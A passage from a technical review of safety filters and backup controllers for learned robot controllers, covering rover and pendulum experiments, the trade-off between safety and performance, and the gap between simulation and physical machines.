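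This last result is weaker than it looks. Nesti and colleagues tested the distances in front of the rover at its top speed of about 3 metres per second. They made the side distances smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, and they justified this by the network's limit of 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, so the justification no longer applied, even though the rover avoided the walls in one run at double speed.

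The study's details about hardware and engineering effort are more useful than most benchmark scores. The safety software needed one of four processor cores for the pendulum and two of four for the rover. The team had to divide sensors and network ports between the two systems, which complicated debugging, and needed several attempts to get communication between them working. Once it worked, 99 percent of messages on the rover made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. The team did not measure the extra power consumption. It also did not compare either machine with and without the safety software over repeated runs, so the study shows that the design works but not how much safety or performance it adds. Three of the authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

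### When safety and performance rise together

A filter can improve performance most easily if an accident ends the task. Suppose a controller earns q points per step, fails with probability p at each step, and runs for at most T steps. On average it earns

q · (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p

If a filter prevents every failure but reduces the reward to q′ per step, the system earns q′T. The filter therefore improves the return whenever

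q′/q > (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/(pT)

For runs of 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.10 if the controller fails once in 100 steps, 0.63 if it fails once in 1,000, and 0.95 if it fails once in 10,000. A filter that halves the reward per step therefore greatly improves performance for the worst of these controllers and clearly reduces it for the other two. Experiments tend to make a filter look good for performance when the controllers are under-trained, and to show only the lost reward when they are excellent.

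Whether safety reduces performance can also depend on how a benchmark scores accidents. When a pendulum run ends at the first failure, unsafe behaviour already lowers the return, so the safest policy may also have the best return. In Safety Gym, the run continues after a violation and the reward does not include a penalty for it, so a stricter safety limit can never raise the best attainable return.

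A filter can also make exploration more productive, as it apparently did for control timing. This benefit is less reliable because the learned controller may come to depend on the filter, as many of Hamilton and colleagues' controllers did.

Safety and performance conflict when the best route runs close to the safety boundary. Nesti and colleagues faced this conflict in their corridor, where wider safety distances would have stopped the rover repeatedly. A better model or a tighter certificate can reduce the performance loss by letting the plant go closer to the true boundary without making it less safe.

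Safety and performance also conflict when the backup controller cannot make progress, as happened with shielding in Kim and colleagues' hallway. Training the learned controller further would not have helped, because the shield's safety test would have blocked any controller at the same point in the hallway.

### From small tasks to real plants

Small simulated tasks are good for exposing mistakes. A run takes seconds, failures are harmless, and researchers can change one part of a design at a time. If a training method cannot balance a simulated pole, there is little reason to try it on an aircraft. Success on these tasks is less informative, partly because conventional methods solve them easily. Nesti and colleagues note that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network.

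Most of these tasks also require the controller to hold a plant near a resting point. Linear backups and ellipsoids work best on such tasks, and the backup has the same goal as the learned controller. Haroon and colleagues state that their method covers only these tasks and excludes navigation and handling objects. Even within this class, their proof covered the 6-variable quadrotor but failed for the 12-variable one at the update rate they chose.

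To test the effect of an inaccurate model, Haroon and colleagues changed the simulated masses by 30 percent without updating the filter's model. With a lighter cart, the check intervened in 14 percent of steps and the average interval fell by 37 percent, but every run still finished safely. The model error only reduced performance here, though an error that made the check too permissive could make runs unsafe.

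Detailed simulators and laboratory machines fill part of the gap. Damare and colleagues' industrial simulator included realistic power lines and a network connection slow enough to delay every command. Nesti and colleagues' laboratory tests involved slippery floors, a real lidar and a chip that nearly missed its deadline. None of these problems appear in a standard pendulum simulation, where commands arrive instantly and the controller knows the exact state.

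The most useful next test would run the same controller and filter on a simple model, a detailed simulator and a physical machine, and report the same measures each time. The learned controller may be too dangerous to run alone on the machine, in which case engineers could not directly measure how much the filter reduces performance. They could estimate it by simulating how each run would have ended without the switch, and counting the time lost to the backup only where the learned controller would have finished safely.
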